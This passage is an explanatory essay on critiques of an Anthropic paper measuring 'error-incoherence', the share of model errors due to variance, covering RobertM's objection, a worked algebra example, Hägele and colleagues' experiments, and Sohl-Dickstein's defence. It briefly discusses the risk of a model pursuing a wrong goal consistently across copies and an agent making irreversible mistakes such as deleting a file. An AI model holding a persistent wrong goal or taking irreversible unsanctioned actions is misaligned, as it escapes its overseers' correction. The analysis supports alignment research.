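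In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper's definition of incoherence doesn't match what people mean by an incoherent agent. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of a millionth would be almost entirely "incoherent", even though it would hardly ever make a mistake.

A little algebra supports this complaint. Suppose a program has to pass a single test, and the model that writes it succeeds in a share p of its attempts. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the right answer is always 1. Then the squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the total error is 1 − p. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, which is p. It is 0.9 for a model that passes 90% of the time and 0.1 for one that passes 10% of the time, so on a single test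 of this kind, a model becomes more "incoherent" as it gets better. This can't explain the main finding about longer reasoning, since models tend to do worse on the questions they reason about for longest, but it makes the comparisons between large and small models hard to interpret.

Models may reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had less consistent errors. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) objects that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and have little to do with the models.

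The measure also has only a loose connection with the axioms. Someone who always chooses Gambles 1 and 4, or always goes around the same circle of preferences, violates the axioms but has no variance. A good poker player, by contrast, varies their play on purpose and may be maximizing expected utility. One of the authors acknowledged in the comments on RobertM's post that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and the current version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence" instead.

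Another author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the paper's main point against RobertM's objection that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this work reduces errors overall, but that nobody is trying to change how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. He thought it much better for a model's failures to be inconsistent, because a wrong goal would then not persist across copies of the model or over time.

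Pressure to succeed at long tasks penalizes random and consistent mistakes equally if they do equal harm, so it doesn't particularly favor systems that fail like an agent with a stable utility function. Builders can reduce the randomness in other ways, such as averaging. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But averaging works only where a system can make several attempts before any of them takes effect, so it can't help an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file.
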